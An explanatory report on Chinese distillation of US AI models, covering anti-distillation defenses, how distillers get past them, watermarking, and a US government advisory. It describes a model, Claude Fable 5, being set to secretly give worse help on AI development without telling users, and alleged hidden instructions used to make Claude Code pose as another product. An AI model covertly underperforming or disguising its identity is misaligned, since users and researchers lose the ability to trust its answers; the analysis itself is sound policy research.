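Chinese state media described the April report as evidence of American "anxiety over China's rapid progress", according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). In May, an AI governance center in Shanghai made a more specific objection. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that the Forum began as a body for safety research and best practices, then took on a role outside its stated agenda. In the article's account, US companies that have spent billions of dollars on training want to stop cheaper competitors from reducing their return. The article also warns against using security as a pretext to exclude competition.

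The Forum had a mandate from its launch in 2023 to share information about AI risks, and its 2025 agreement covered unauthorized access to models. It published its brief on distillation six weeks before Bloomberg's story. But it hadn't announced that members were exchanging information to catch distillers, which the public learned from anonymous sources.

The charge of a competitive purpose is stronger. The Forum designed its 2025 agreement for serious risks to national security and public safety, but Bloomberg described a search for the much broader category of terms-of-service violations. A Chinese chatbot that copied ChatGPT's way of answering customer complaints would break OpenAI's terms and might take some of its business, but it wouldn't endanger the public. Bloomberg also reported, from one anonymous source, that US officials estimate unauthorized distillation costs Silicon Valley's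 AI companies billions of dollars in annual profit.

The Forum argues that distillation is a safety problem because a student model can acquire the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards. Meserole told Congress that government-linked hackers could use such a model against the United States, and that anyone could misuse it if its developer released it openly. Any capable model without safeguards poses this danger, including one trained entirely on its developer's own data. Distillation adds to the danger only to the extent that it brings such models sooner or makes them more capable. Meserole testified that the US lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6, and that distillation had contributed, but didn't quantify its contribution.

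The Frontier Model Forum doesn't appear to have answered the Fudan article directly. The nearest thing to a reply is its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which came out eight days before the article and doesn't mention distillation. It limits members to nine uses of shared information, all related to safety or security, such as improving threat detection "solely for safety and security purposes". Under these rules, OpenAI could not use a warning from Google to plan its prices, but it is unclear whether blocking a competitor that copies a harmless skill counts as security.

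The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found it unclear exactly how members implement and use the agreement. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but for tax purposes it is a business league, a type of organization that exists to promote its members' common interests.

ProMarket, an American publication on competition policy, has raised a similar concern about another AI alliance. It warned that a security coalition around Anthropic's Claude Mythos model could become a front for an illegal cartel, and suggested that companies describe their plans to the Justice Department and ask for a formal view of whether the plans are legal. If the Forum's members did this for distillation, they would have to explain to someone outside the industry which copying they consider a security threat and how they plan to respond together.

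## Changing a model's answers so that copies learn less

Classifiers, bans and shared warnings are meant to keep distillers away from a model. In case some get through, a provider can also alter its answers so that a student model learns less from them. Anthropic was developing such safeguards in February 2026, and in September the NSA, CISA and FBI advised US companies to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers. A related technique leaves the answers just as useful but hides a mark in them, so that the provider can later recognize a student model trained on them.

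### Choosing words that harm the student

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) devised the best-known method in *Antidistillation Sampling*. A model usually has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and the method steers it toward those that a student model learns less from.

The provider doesn't know which student the distiller will train, so it uses a stand-in called the proxy student. It measures the proxy's loss on a chosen task, such as solving math problems. The loss is a number that rises as the proxy gets worse at the task. Training the proxy for one small step on each possible next token would show how much each token raises the loss, but this would be far too slow because the model has many thousands of tokens to choose from at every point in an answer.

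Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For a small training step, the rise in the loss depends on how closely two changes to the proxy's weights line up: the change that makes the token more likely and the change that makes the proxy worse at the task. If they line up, a slightly worse proxy will also give that token a higher probability. The provider can therefore prepare two copies of the proxy in advance, one slightly worse at the task and one slightly better, and compare their probabilities for every token at once:

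Δ(v) = [log p(v | x; θ_P + εg) − log p(v | x; θ_P − εg)] / 2ε

Here v is a possible next token, x is the prompt and the answer so far, and p(v | x; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to v. The proxy's weights are θ_P, g is the gradient of the loss (the direction of change that raises it fastest), and ε is a small number that sets how far apart the copies are. Δ(v) is positive when the worse copy gives the token a higher probability than the better copy does.

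The teacher then chooses each token with probability

P(v) = (1/Z) exp[log p(v | x; θ_T) / τ + λΔ(v)]

where θ_T stands for the teacher's weights, τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and λ is the strength of the defense. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary sampling.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher would normally write "so" 60% of the time and "then" 40% of the time. If λΔ is −0.5 for "so" and +0.5 for "then", the probabilities become 36% and 64%. A boost of +0.5 would barely affect a stray word with a probability of 0.01%. But if λΔ for that word were 9, its weight would be multiplied by about 8,100, and the teacher would write it almost half the time. A strong setting can therefore fill an answer with nonsense.

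### How much the student and the teacher lose

The main experiments used a 7-billion-weight teacher, which DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and a 3-billion-weight student from Meta's Llama family. The proxy came from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the defense had to work on a different kind of student from the one used to design it. Savani and colleagues tested the models on GSM8K (grade-school math problems), MATH (harder, competition-style problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects).

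On MMLU, the teacher scored 72% without the defense, and a student distilled from it scored 52%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the student's score to as low as 40% while reducing the teacher's accuracy by 4%. When the researchers instead added randomness by raising the temperature until the teacher lost the same amount of accuracy, the student still scored about 52%. The student's drop therefore came from the defense's choice of tokens rather than from added randomness alone.

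The defense can even leave the student worse than before distillation, but only if the teacher loses much of its own accuracy. Savani and colleagues did this with the teacher still at 70% accuracy, whereas raising the temperature did so only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Few customers would pay for a model that had lost so much accuracy. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, judge that even a 10% relative loss would probably be too much for a company to accept.

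Accuracy also understates the harm to honest users. In one sample from a teacher with 82% accuracy, the reasoning was readable, but the answer called the girl in the problem "Stingy Betty" for no reason. In another, at about 71% accuracy, the teacher repeated the word "fiber", said it wasn't designed to help with painting sales, and then correctly solved the problem, which was about painting sales. A test that checks only the final number would mark that answer correct. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) therefore argues that researchers must also measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable.

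Antidistillation sampling also takes more computing power, because each token requires one pass through the teacher and two through the proxy. With a teacher of 7 billion weights and a proxy of 3 billion, this nearly doubles the work. The proportional increase would be smaller for a much larger teacher, if a small proxy could still predict what harms a large student. In a talk also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, Zico Kolter, one of the method's inventors, called it "not a practical approach yet by any means".

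### What happens when the distiller responds

In the original experiments, the student's maker trained it on whatever the teacher wrote. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) repeated the GSM8K experiment with the same models but did a simple clean-up of the collected text before training. This significantly raised the student's accuracy, and it required no further requests to the teacher and no knowledge of the defense. The strange passages that annoy honest users also make the altered answers easy to spot.

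*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tries to fix this by changing only a few influential parts of each trace, so that the rest stays coherent. But distillers can adapt in other ways. *The Distillation Game* tested student models that give more weight to the most useful examples. These students recovered substantially more capability on GSM8K and MATH than ordinary tests of the same defenses suggest. The paper also proposes a defense that uses less compute by combining the teacher's predictions with a proxy's. Against these students, it performed much closer to the methods that use more compute, and it produced better reasoning text.

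A more basic problem is that developers usually keep training a model after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues trained students with half a billion weights on answers altered at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's relative accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three settings made the students worse at first. But after reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered answers, and better than one that had skipped distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and it also made the teacher's own answers very inaccurate.

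Reinforcement learning can undo the damage because it needs only an occasional correct attempt to reward. If a student solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If the student model has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, it has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If the altered answers halve the chance per attempt to 2.5%, the chance of at least one success is still 80%. A defense that halves the student's accuracy on hard problems may therefore still let it learn to solve most of them with further training.

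The experiments covered only math and used student models with at most 3 billion weights, so the result may not hold for a leading model that writes software. The objection is still serious because the Chinese developers accused of distillation use reinforcement learning. Antidistillation sampling might raise their costs, but there is little evidence that it would stop them.

### Rewriting the reasoning

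A provider can also let the teacher reason normally and change the text before the user sees it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, gave each reasoning trace to a second model with instructions to make it less useful for training while keeping the answer correct. They set two conditions:

A(S) − A(S′) > δ  and  A(T) − A(T′) ≤ ε

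A is accuracy, S is a student trained on the original traces, and S′ is one trained on the rewritten traces. T is the teacher, and T′ is the teacher after rewriting. Rewriting must lower the student's accuracy by more than a large margin δ and the teacher's by no more than a small margin ε. To find good rewriting instructions, the researchers had another model propose candidates and scored each by how much it harmed a set of proxy students.

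With the best instructions, students scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, up to 61% lower than when they trained on the original traces. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the model that rewrote its traces, which had about 120 billion weights to the teacher's 7 billion, corrected its mistakes. OpenAI or Anthropic might not see such a large advantage over antidistillation sampling, because neither would have a better model to correct its best one, and a cheaper rewriter might introduce errors.

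Because the rewriting instructions deliberately weaken the reasoning, someone checking homework may get the right answer with a worse explanation, a drawback that the teacher's score doesn't measure. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) takes a gentler approach, based on the idea that people and models learn from different features of a text. It removes the model's remarks to itself and puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that support it. Its tests included human judgments of whether the information was preserved. Ma and colleagues consider it better at preserving meaning but find that it has a limited effect on student models.

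Paraphrasing the rewritten traces or giving extra weight to the most informative steps made Ma and colleagues' student models even worse, so the method resisted two responses that a distiller might try. But the experiments didn't test what happens when a developer mixes in data from other models or follows distillation with reinforcement learning. Rewriting also gives little protection against a distiller who wants only the final answers, because those stay correct.

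OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already shorten their models' reasoning by showing summaries of it. Javaheri and colleagues tested whether summaries protect Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 from distillation. They used the summaries and answers to reconstruct approximate reasoning, then trained a small Llama model on it. After reinforcement learning, the Llama model did about as well as one trained on full reasoning traces from Claude or GPT-5 mini. They had no full Gemini traces for comparison.

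In OpenAI's own experiment on cybersecurity skills, by contrast, full traces kept a clear advantage over summaries after a light round of reinforcement learning, at least when the students could reason at length. But OpenAI trained its student directly on the summaries, without first reconstructing the missing steps. The results may differ because reconstruction recovers much of what summaries remove, or because math is easier to relearn than cybersecurity. Either way, OpenAI's figures probably overstate the protection against a distiller who processes the summaries first.

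### Marking answers to recognize a copy

A watermark gives the provider a way to show afterward that a student model learned from the provider's model, but it doesn't make the answers less useful for training.

In a common watermark design, the teacher model uses a secret key and the last few words to split the possible next tokens into a "green" half and a "red" half. It makes a new split before each token and slightly favors the green half. Readers notice nothing unusual, but a student model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. Researchers call such a watermark "radioactive" because traces of it pass into the student.

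To test a suspected copy, the provider asks it to predict the next token at many points in a text and counts how often the prediction is green. An innocent model should be right about half the time by chance. The number of standard deviations above chance is

z = (G − N/2) / (√N / 2)

where N is the number of independent predictions and G is the number that are green. If 5,300 of 10,000 predictions are green, z is 6, and chance would produce a result that high only about once in a billion tests.

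Mixing in other data weakens the mark. If it cut the excess of green predictions from 3% to 0.3%, the provider would need a million predictions, 100 times as many, to get the same z. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, reports a test that used the suspected model's weights. When only 10% of the fine-tuning data carried the mark, the probability of getting the test's result by chance was below 1 in 10 billion. A test without access to the weights could also detect the mark at that share, with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Lighter fine-tuning methods, which train only a small set of added weights, left a fainter mark.

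By the earlier estimate, the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February could make up about 15% of a fine-tuning set. If Claude's answers had carried a mark and DeepSeek had fine-tuned a model on all of them, Anthropic might have been able to detect the mark in that model. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so Anthropic could have used the more sensitive test. Detecting the mark would have linked the answers to a particular model, which OpenAI's letter to Congress does not do.

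But watermarking doesn't stop the copying. *TextSeal* (2026) trained students with 3 billion weights on reasoning about 5,000 math problems, comparing three kinds of watermark with an unmarked control. All the students improved by 10–15% on GSM8K, and the watermarks made no significant difference. *Watermark Basins* (2026) repeated the comparison with 100 students, each trained on text marked with a different key, and they matched a student trained on unmarked text.

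Ma and colleagues used a different mark, which teaches the student a secret association between two phrases. The provider later gives the student one phrase and checks whether it produces the other. The rewriting model inserted the association into 10% of the traces. The researchers ran 100 trials for each student model and each number of questions:

| Student model | Mark found with 5 questions | Mark found with 20 questions | False alarms with 5 and 20 questions |
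|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 100% | 100% | 0% and 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 55% | 99% | 0% and 0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 98% | 100% | 0% and 0% |

The same test didn't detect a green-list mark in either Llama student, probably because 20 answers contain too few words for a statistical test. The secret association also survived filtering, paraphrasing and a method designed to remove watermarks, all of which made the student worse at math. But the distiller in these tests didn't know what the mark was and copied only one teacher. The false alarm rates are also uncertain, because no false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the trials for each student type repeated the test on the same unmarked model. A company that wanted to accuse a competitor in court would need to test many models that weren't trained on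 its answers.

A statistical mark has little effect on honest users, since it only changes choices between words that would serve equally well. The secret association is more intrusive because it puts an irrelevant statement into one trace in ten. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* tries to get a stronger mark for the same loss of quality by using a proxy student, as in antidistillation sampling. It makes its largest changes to words to which the proxy already assigns high probability, so that a real student is more likely to learn them.

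A teacher model can pass a mark to its students even through grades. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students received only numerical scores from the teacher and still acquired a detectable preference for certain forms of answer and ways of solving problems. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude as a grader, and rewriting Claude's reasoning traces would not change the scores it gives. The mark remained detectable after further ordinary training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

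### What companies have put into use

No company is known to use antidistillation sampling in a product. The closest confirmed measures are summaries and paraphrases. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of a company document, describes one such measure, which applied only to Claude Fable 5. When the text that Claude showed between its uses of software tools was 50 to 500 tokens long, a smaller model, Haiku 4.5, rewrote it as a shorter paraphrase.

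Anthropic tested these defenses by training models on real transcripts. The defenses clearly reduced how much the models improved at programming and cybersecurity, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic called the defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. The test may have overstated how well they work, because it didn't include reinforcement learning, according to Javaheri and colleagues.

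Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed another defense. According to Libon and colleagues, Anthropic's API silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to the hidden instructions in some sessions. A model trained on records of those sessions might learn to call these tools. There are no published results on whether the defense harmed a model trained this way.

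Watermarks are also coming into use, for a different reason. In *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026), Anthropic announced that future Claude models would mark their text to comply with the European Union's AI Act. The method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, chooses between words such as "overcast" and "grey" using a secret key and the preceding words instead of an ordinary random number. Anthropic says this has no practical effect on quality. The mark is sparse in code, where most words have to be exact, and a complete rewrite removes it.

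Anthropic didn't present this watermark as a defense against distillation, and it would be an imperfect one. Programming is one of the skills that distillers want most. The mark also doesn't identify the customer who received the text. If a Chinese model showed traces of it, the developer might have opened fraudulent accounts, bought old conversations from a reseller, or trained on web pages that other people had written with Claude. Anthropic would still need its account records to tell these possibilities apart.

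Secretly giving some customers worse answers is more contentious, as Anthropic discovered in June. The company had decided to make Fable 5 less effective, without telling users, when they asked for help building leading language models, according to a document published with the model and quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. The methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. These measures targeted AI development more generally, but they worked much as a secret defense against distillation would.

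Researchers objected that they could no longer tell whether a poor answer was a genuine failure. Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, and Fable 5 now visibly passes flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company told Wired in a statement that Willison quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

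The US agencies' advice to subtly alter answers raises the same problem. Most of the accounts that a classifier flags may be legitimate, so altering answers for all of them could mostly harm honest customers. These customers may never notice that their answers are slightly worse, whereas they would know to complain if they lost their accounts. Altered answers may not fool distillers for long either, since the agencies also report that Chinese companies check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

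## The US government's advisory and the dispute over how much was copied

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory broadly supports OpenAI's letter to Congress, but its account of DeepSeek contains dates that can't all be right. The agencies also went much further than OpenAI, calling distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

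### What the agencies alleged

The NSA, CISA and FBI said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. Some requests went directly to the US developers' APIs or to cloud providers that host the models. Others went through third-party aggregators or gray-market proxies known as "transfer stations", the unauthorized resellers OpenAI had complained about.

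The companies also allegedly saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so someone who uses the full allowance pays far less per token than an API customer. The agencies therefore advised US companies to compare each subscription with its usage, and to look for new accounts that immediately use the maximum. These checks would also flag legitimate users, such as a freelance programmer who subscribes to run coding agents all day.

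The agencies' three recommendations were that US companies improve detection, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. Altering answers has serious weaknesses as a defense. The advice on sharing goes beyond what the Frontier Model Forum does, since the Forum doesn't include aggregators, but it doesn't resolve the legal doubts about sharing.

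The agencies said DeepSeek had run an organized campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1. The company allegedly wanted reasoning ability and more ordinary skills, such as legal work, creative writing and answering questions. The agencies also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the distilled data.

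### Where the agencies' evidence came from

Like OpenAI's letter, the advisory says that Chinese companies hide behind intermediaries, that resellers help them, and that DeepSeek distilled American models. But it does little to confirm OpenAI's two specific claims about DeepSeek, because its passage on the company doesn't mention accounts associated with DeepSeek employees or code they wrote to collect outputs.

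The passage cites only one source, DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, and only for the training cost. The agencies did not explain there how they knew the rest. They also stated as fact that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, although AI researchers had said in July that there was no good evidence of this.

The agencies may have learned much of this from the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic strongly promoted the investigation, according to Caixin Global, a Chinese business publication. The allegation that MiniMax used hidden instructions to make Anthropic's Claude Code behave as though it were a MiniMax product could have come from Anthropic's own logs. If the agencies mostly repeated what the companies had told them, the advisory does not independently confirm the companies' reports.

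Some of the information probably came from elsewhere. The agencies listed Grok among the targets, but its developer, xAI, was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum in August. xAI may have spoken to the agencies directly, or the agencies may have had their own intelligence. The claim that the Chinese government "likely" knew about the distillation can't have come from API logs alone. If the agencies followed the US intelligence community's usual scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80%.

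The public evidence is better for Chinese developers' use of American models in training, because some developers have written about it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

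The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* draws on Chinese studies that used American models from 2023 and 2024. It argues that Chinese organizations have good reason to conceal distillation, so published work shows only the minimum of what they can do. Researchers at CNAS found independent evidence of the reseller market by scanning the internet for servers running software that resellers commonly use. A disproportionate number were in Hong Kong and Singapore.

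This makes the accusation less surprising, since researchers at a leading university and a large technology company were openly doing the training part of what OpenAI described. But it doesn't show that DeepSeek employees disguised their access to OpenAI's models.

### Dates that don't fit

The agencies listed 12 American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek's *Change Log* dates V3 to 26 December 2024 and R1 to 20 January 2025. Most of the 12 models did not exist by then.

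DeepSeek later released several updates under the same names, which could explain part of the list. The table gives the first version of V3 or R1 released after each American model.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release date | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
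| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI released no models with those names. The agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini by the first, and GPT-4.1 nano by the second.

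Some of the gaps in the table are too short for distillation to be realistic. DeepSeek would have had six days to collect answers from Claude Sonnet 4, train R1-0528 on them and test the result. It would have had two weeks to do the same with GPT-5 for V3.1, although another update, V3.1-Terminus, followed on 22 September.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the hardest to explain. It was released on the same day as an experimental version of DeepSeek's V3.2, and Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* confirms its release date. Only the final V3.2, released two months later, could plausibly have been trained on its outputs. The whole list makes sense only if "V3" includes V3.2 and "mid-2025" extends to at least the autumn. DeepSeek could also have obtained Sonnet 4.5 months before its release, but the agencies didn't allege that.

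No version of R1 could have been distilled from every model on the list. The last version came out in May 2025, before Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the original R1, which caused the fall in technology stocks, the only possible teachers on the list are GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini, none of which is a reasoning model. The list omits o1, the obvious teacher, although the agencies say DeepSeek was after reasoning ability.

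The simplest explanation is that the agencies got the end date wrong, since they date Alibaba's and MiniMax's distillation to late 2025. Alternatively, they may have listed every model DeepSeek used over a long period and linked the list to its two most famous products. Either mistake would leave the basic allegation of distillation intact but make the advisory poor evidence about how DeepSeek built the original R1.

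Other parts of the advisory look loosely compiled too. The agencies say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, three weeks after M2 came out. A later version could explain the discrepancy. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are the same model. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, which Moonshot could learn from without getting around any access controls because OpenAI let anyone download and adapt it for free.

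### DeepSeek's account of its training data

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues, was published in Nature on 17 September 2025. It describes how DeepSeek trained R1 and argues that a model can learn to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added details about its training data in response to reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the fullest account.

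DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model it had trained to predict text, using 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. The company said it hadn't added any synthetic data, meaning text written by AI models for use in training. But it had noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and it acknowledged that V3-Base might have learned from those models indirectly.

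DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3-Base into an experimental model called R1-Zero. A program checked the answers to math problems and ran the code the model wrote, so no other AI model had to grade this work. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To fix this, DeepSeek collected thousands of the model's correct solutions and had human annotators and a language model rewrite them in a more natural style. It used these examples to begin training R1. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the partly trained model solve many more problems and kept about 600,000 correct solutions. It combined them with about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing and translation, some of which it had already used to train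 V3. In the last round of reinforcement learning, some of the grades came from reward models that DeepSeek had trained itself.

By this account, R1's reasoning examples came from DeepSeek's own models. That contradicts the agencies' claim that the company distilled American models to produce training data for the R1 it released in early 2025. The paper doesn't cover V3.2, so both accounts could be true if the agencies were describing DeepSeek's later models.

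The account has two weak points. First, the examples reused from V3 would have carried over anything V3's developers had taken from other companies' models. Second, the web pages containing OpenAI's answers may have mattered more than DeepSeek implied. The company wrote that V3-Base's exposure to worked solutions helped it produce plausible attempts, which reinforcement learning could then improve.

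Between R1-Zero and the finished R1, DeepSeek's score on the AIME math competition rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model responds to general requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%, and the score on Aider-Polyglot, a programming test, rose from 12.2% to 53.3%. These results suggest that any distilled examples in the later stages would have done little for R1's competition math but could have improved its writing, conversation and practical programming. The agencies' list includes several skills of that kind.

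Outsiders can't settle the matter because DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data. The journal's reviewers could judge whether the method would plausibly produce such a model, but they couldn't inspect every training example.

The paper does help assess the agencies' complaint about the $5.6 million. That figure covers only the computing for V3's final training run, and DeepSeek said at the time that it excluded earlier research and experiments. The R1 paper lists 804,745 supervised examples with their average lengths, which come to about 4.3 billion tokens. Even if DeepSeek had bought all of them from o1 at OpenAI's list price of $60 per million tokens, they would have cost about $260,000, less than 5% of $5.6 million. The agencies' point makes more sense if "true cost" means what OpenAI spent developing the teacher model.

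### How much distillation contributed

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of these companies' AI development. But scale and sophistication are mainly evidence of how much the companies wanted the data, not of how much it improved their models.

Toner had reached a different conclusion in her testimony to the Senate on 22 April. She said public information did not make clear how much distillation was helping Chinese developers. It probably helped them somewhat, but was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow US companies so quickly. She considered several other factors at least as important, including innovation by Chinese scientists and theft by other means. In January, for example, a US court had convicted a Chinese national who took confidential information about AI chips while working at Google.

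Toner's judgment was reasonable given the evidence she had, including Anthropic's February report of 16 million exchanges. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported about 190 million. The higher figure makes a large effect more plausible, but it doesn't refute her point that other factors matter too.

CNAS argued in June that the companies would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't worthwhile. It also pointed to Chinese engineers who had discussed their industry's reliance on the technique, and to China's relatively undeveloped market for expert-written training data. These are good reasons to think distillation helps, but weaker evidence that it is essential, because it is cheap enough that a large AI company could sensibly use it for a modest improvement. Lambert's upper estimate for the exchanges disclosed in February is 400 billion tokens, which would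 cost $6 million at Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price of $15 per million output tokens. Resellers may charge less.

CNAS also argued that the text from those exchanges, even if divided among DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, would exceed R1's supervised fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". Using CNAS's figures, an equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large, or about one order of magnitude.

The shares weren't equal, either. On Lambert's assumption about the length of an exchange, DeepSeek's share would be only 35 to 87% of the 4.3 billion tokens of R1 fine-tuning data in its own table. On the same assumption, the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in July would contain 121 to 303 billion tokens, or 28 to 70 times that data. Even if the customers' requests among them were much shorter, the July campaign was clearly large enough to matter.

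*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 accounts. SCSP reached this total by adding up Anthropic's disclosures from February and June, which it describes as unverified allegations. The total leaves out the much larger figures in Anthropic's September report.

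SCSP also compared the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. Reading approximate values from a chart, it found that the American lead shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and then grew to 9 by November 2025. The agencies say Chinese companies were distilling American models heavily while the lead was growing, though it might have grown even more without distillation. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation", because the scores don't show which gains came from copying and which from Chinese engineering.

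A proper test would require a Chinese developer to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the developer's starting model nor its data, and that each run could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Looking at which skills improved doesn't help much either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and science and worse at abstract puzzles. This could be because programming and science are easier to distill, or because Chinese companies concentrate on skills customers will pay for.

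Even a perfect experiment might not show what share of the progress was due to distillation. Suppose a model scores 40 with neither distillation nor reinforcement learning, 50 with distillation alone, 60 with reinforcement learning alone and 80 with both. Removing distillation from the full model lowers its score by 20 points, and removing reinforcement learning lowers it by 30. Those losses add up to 50 points, more than the total gain of 40, because each method makes the other more effective. CNAS describes this kind of interaction, in which a model that has learned from good examples can solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning.

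This may partly explain why informed people disagree. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and both sides have an interest in the answer.

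The best recent evidence is a delay at Z.AI, which had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. If so, Z.AI relied on American models enough that losing them disrupted its schedule.

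The same story suggests computing power matters at least as much to some companies. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects each to take a year or longer if it loses access to overseas computing. Z.AI managed to release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the restrictions are stalling DeepSeek's flagship models too. DeepSeek's change log shows that the company improved its small V4.1-Flash model in October, raising its score on the DeepSWE programming test from 74.2 to 77.0. But by mid-November the log hadn't listed a larger model from the same family, which could reflect either a delay or an ordinary release schedule.

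### The US policy response

The White House made its first major statement on distillation on 23 April 2026, the day after Toner testified. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill US models. He said these campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

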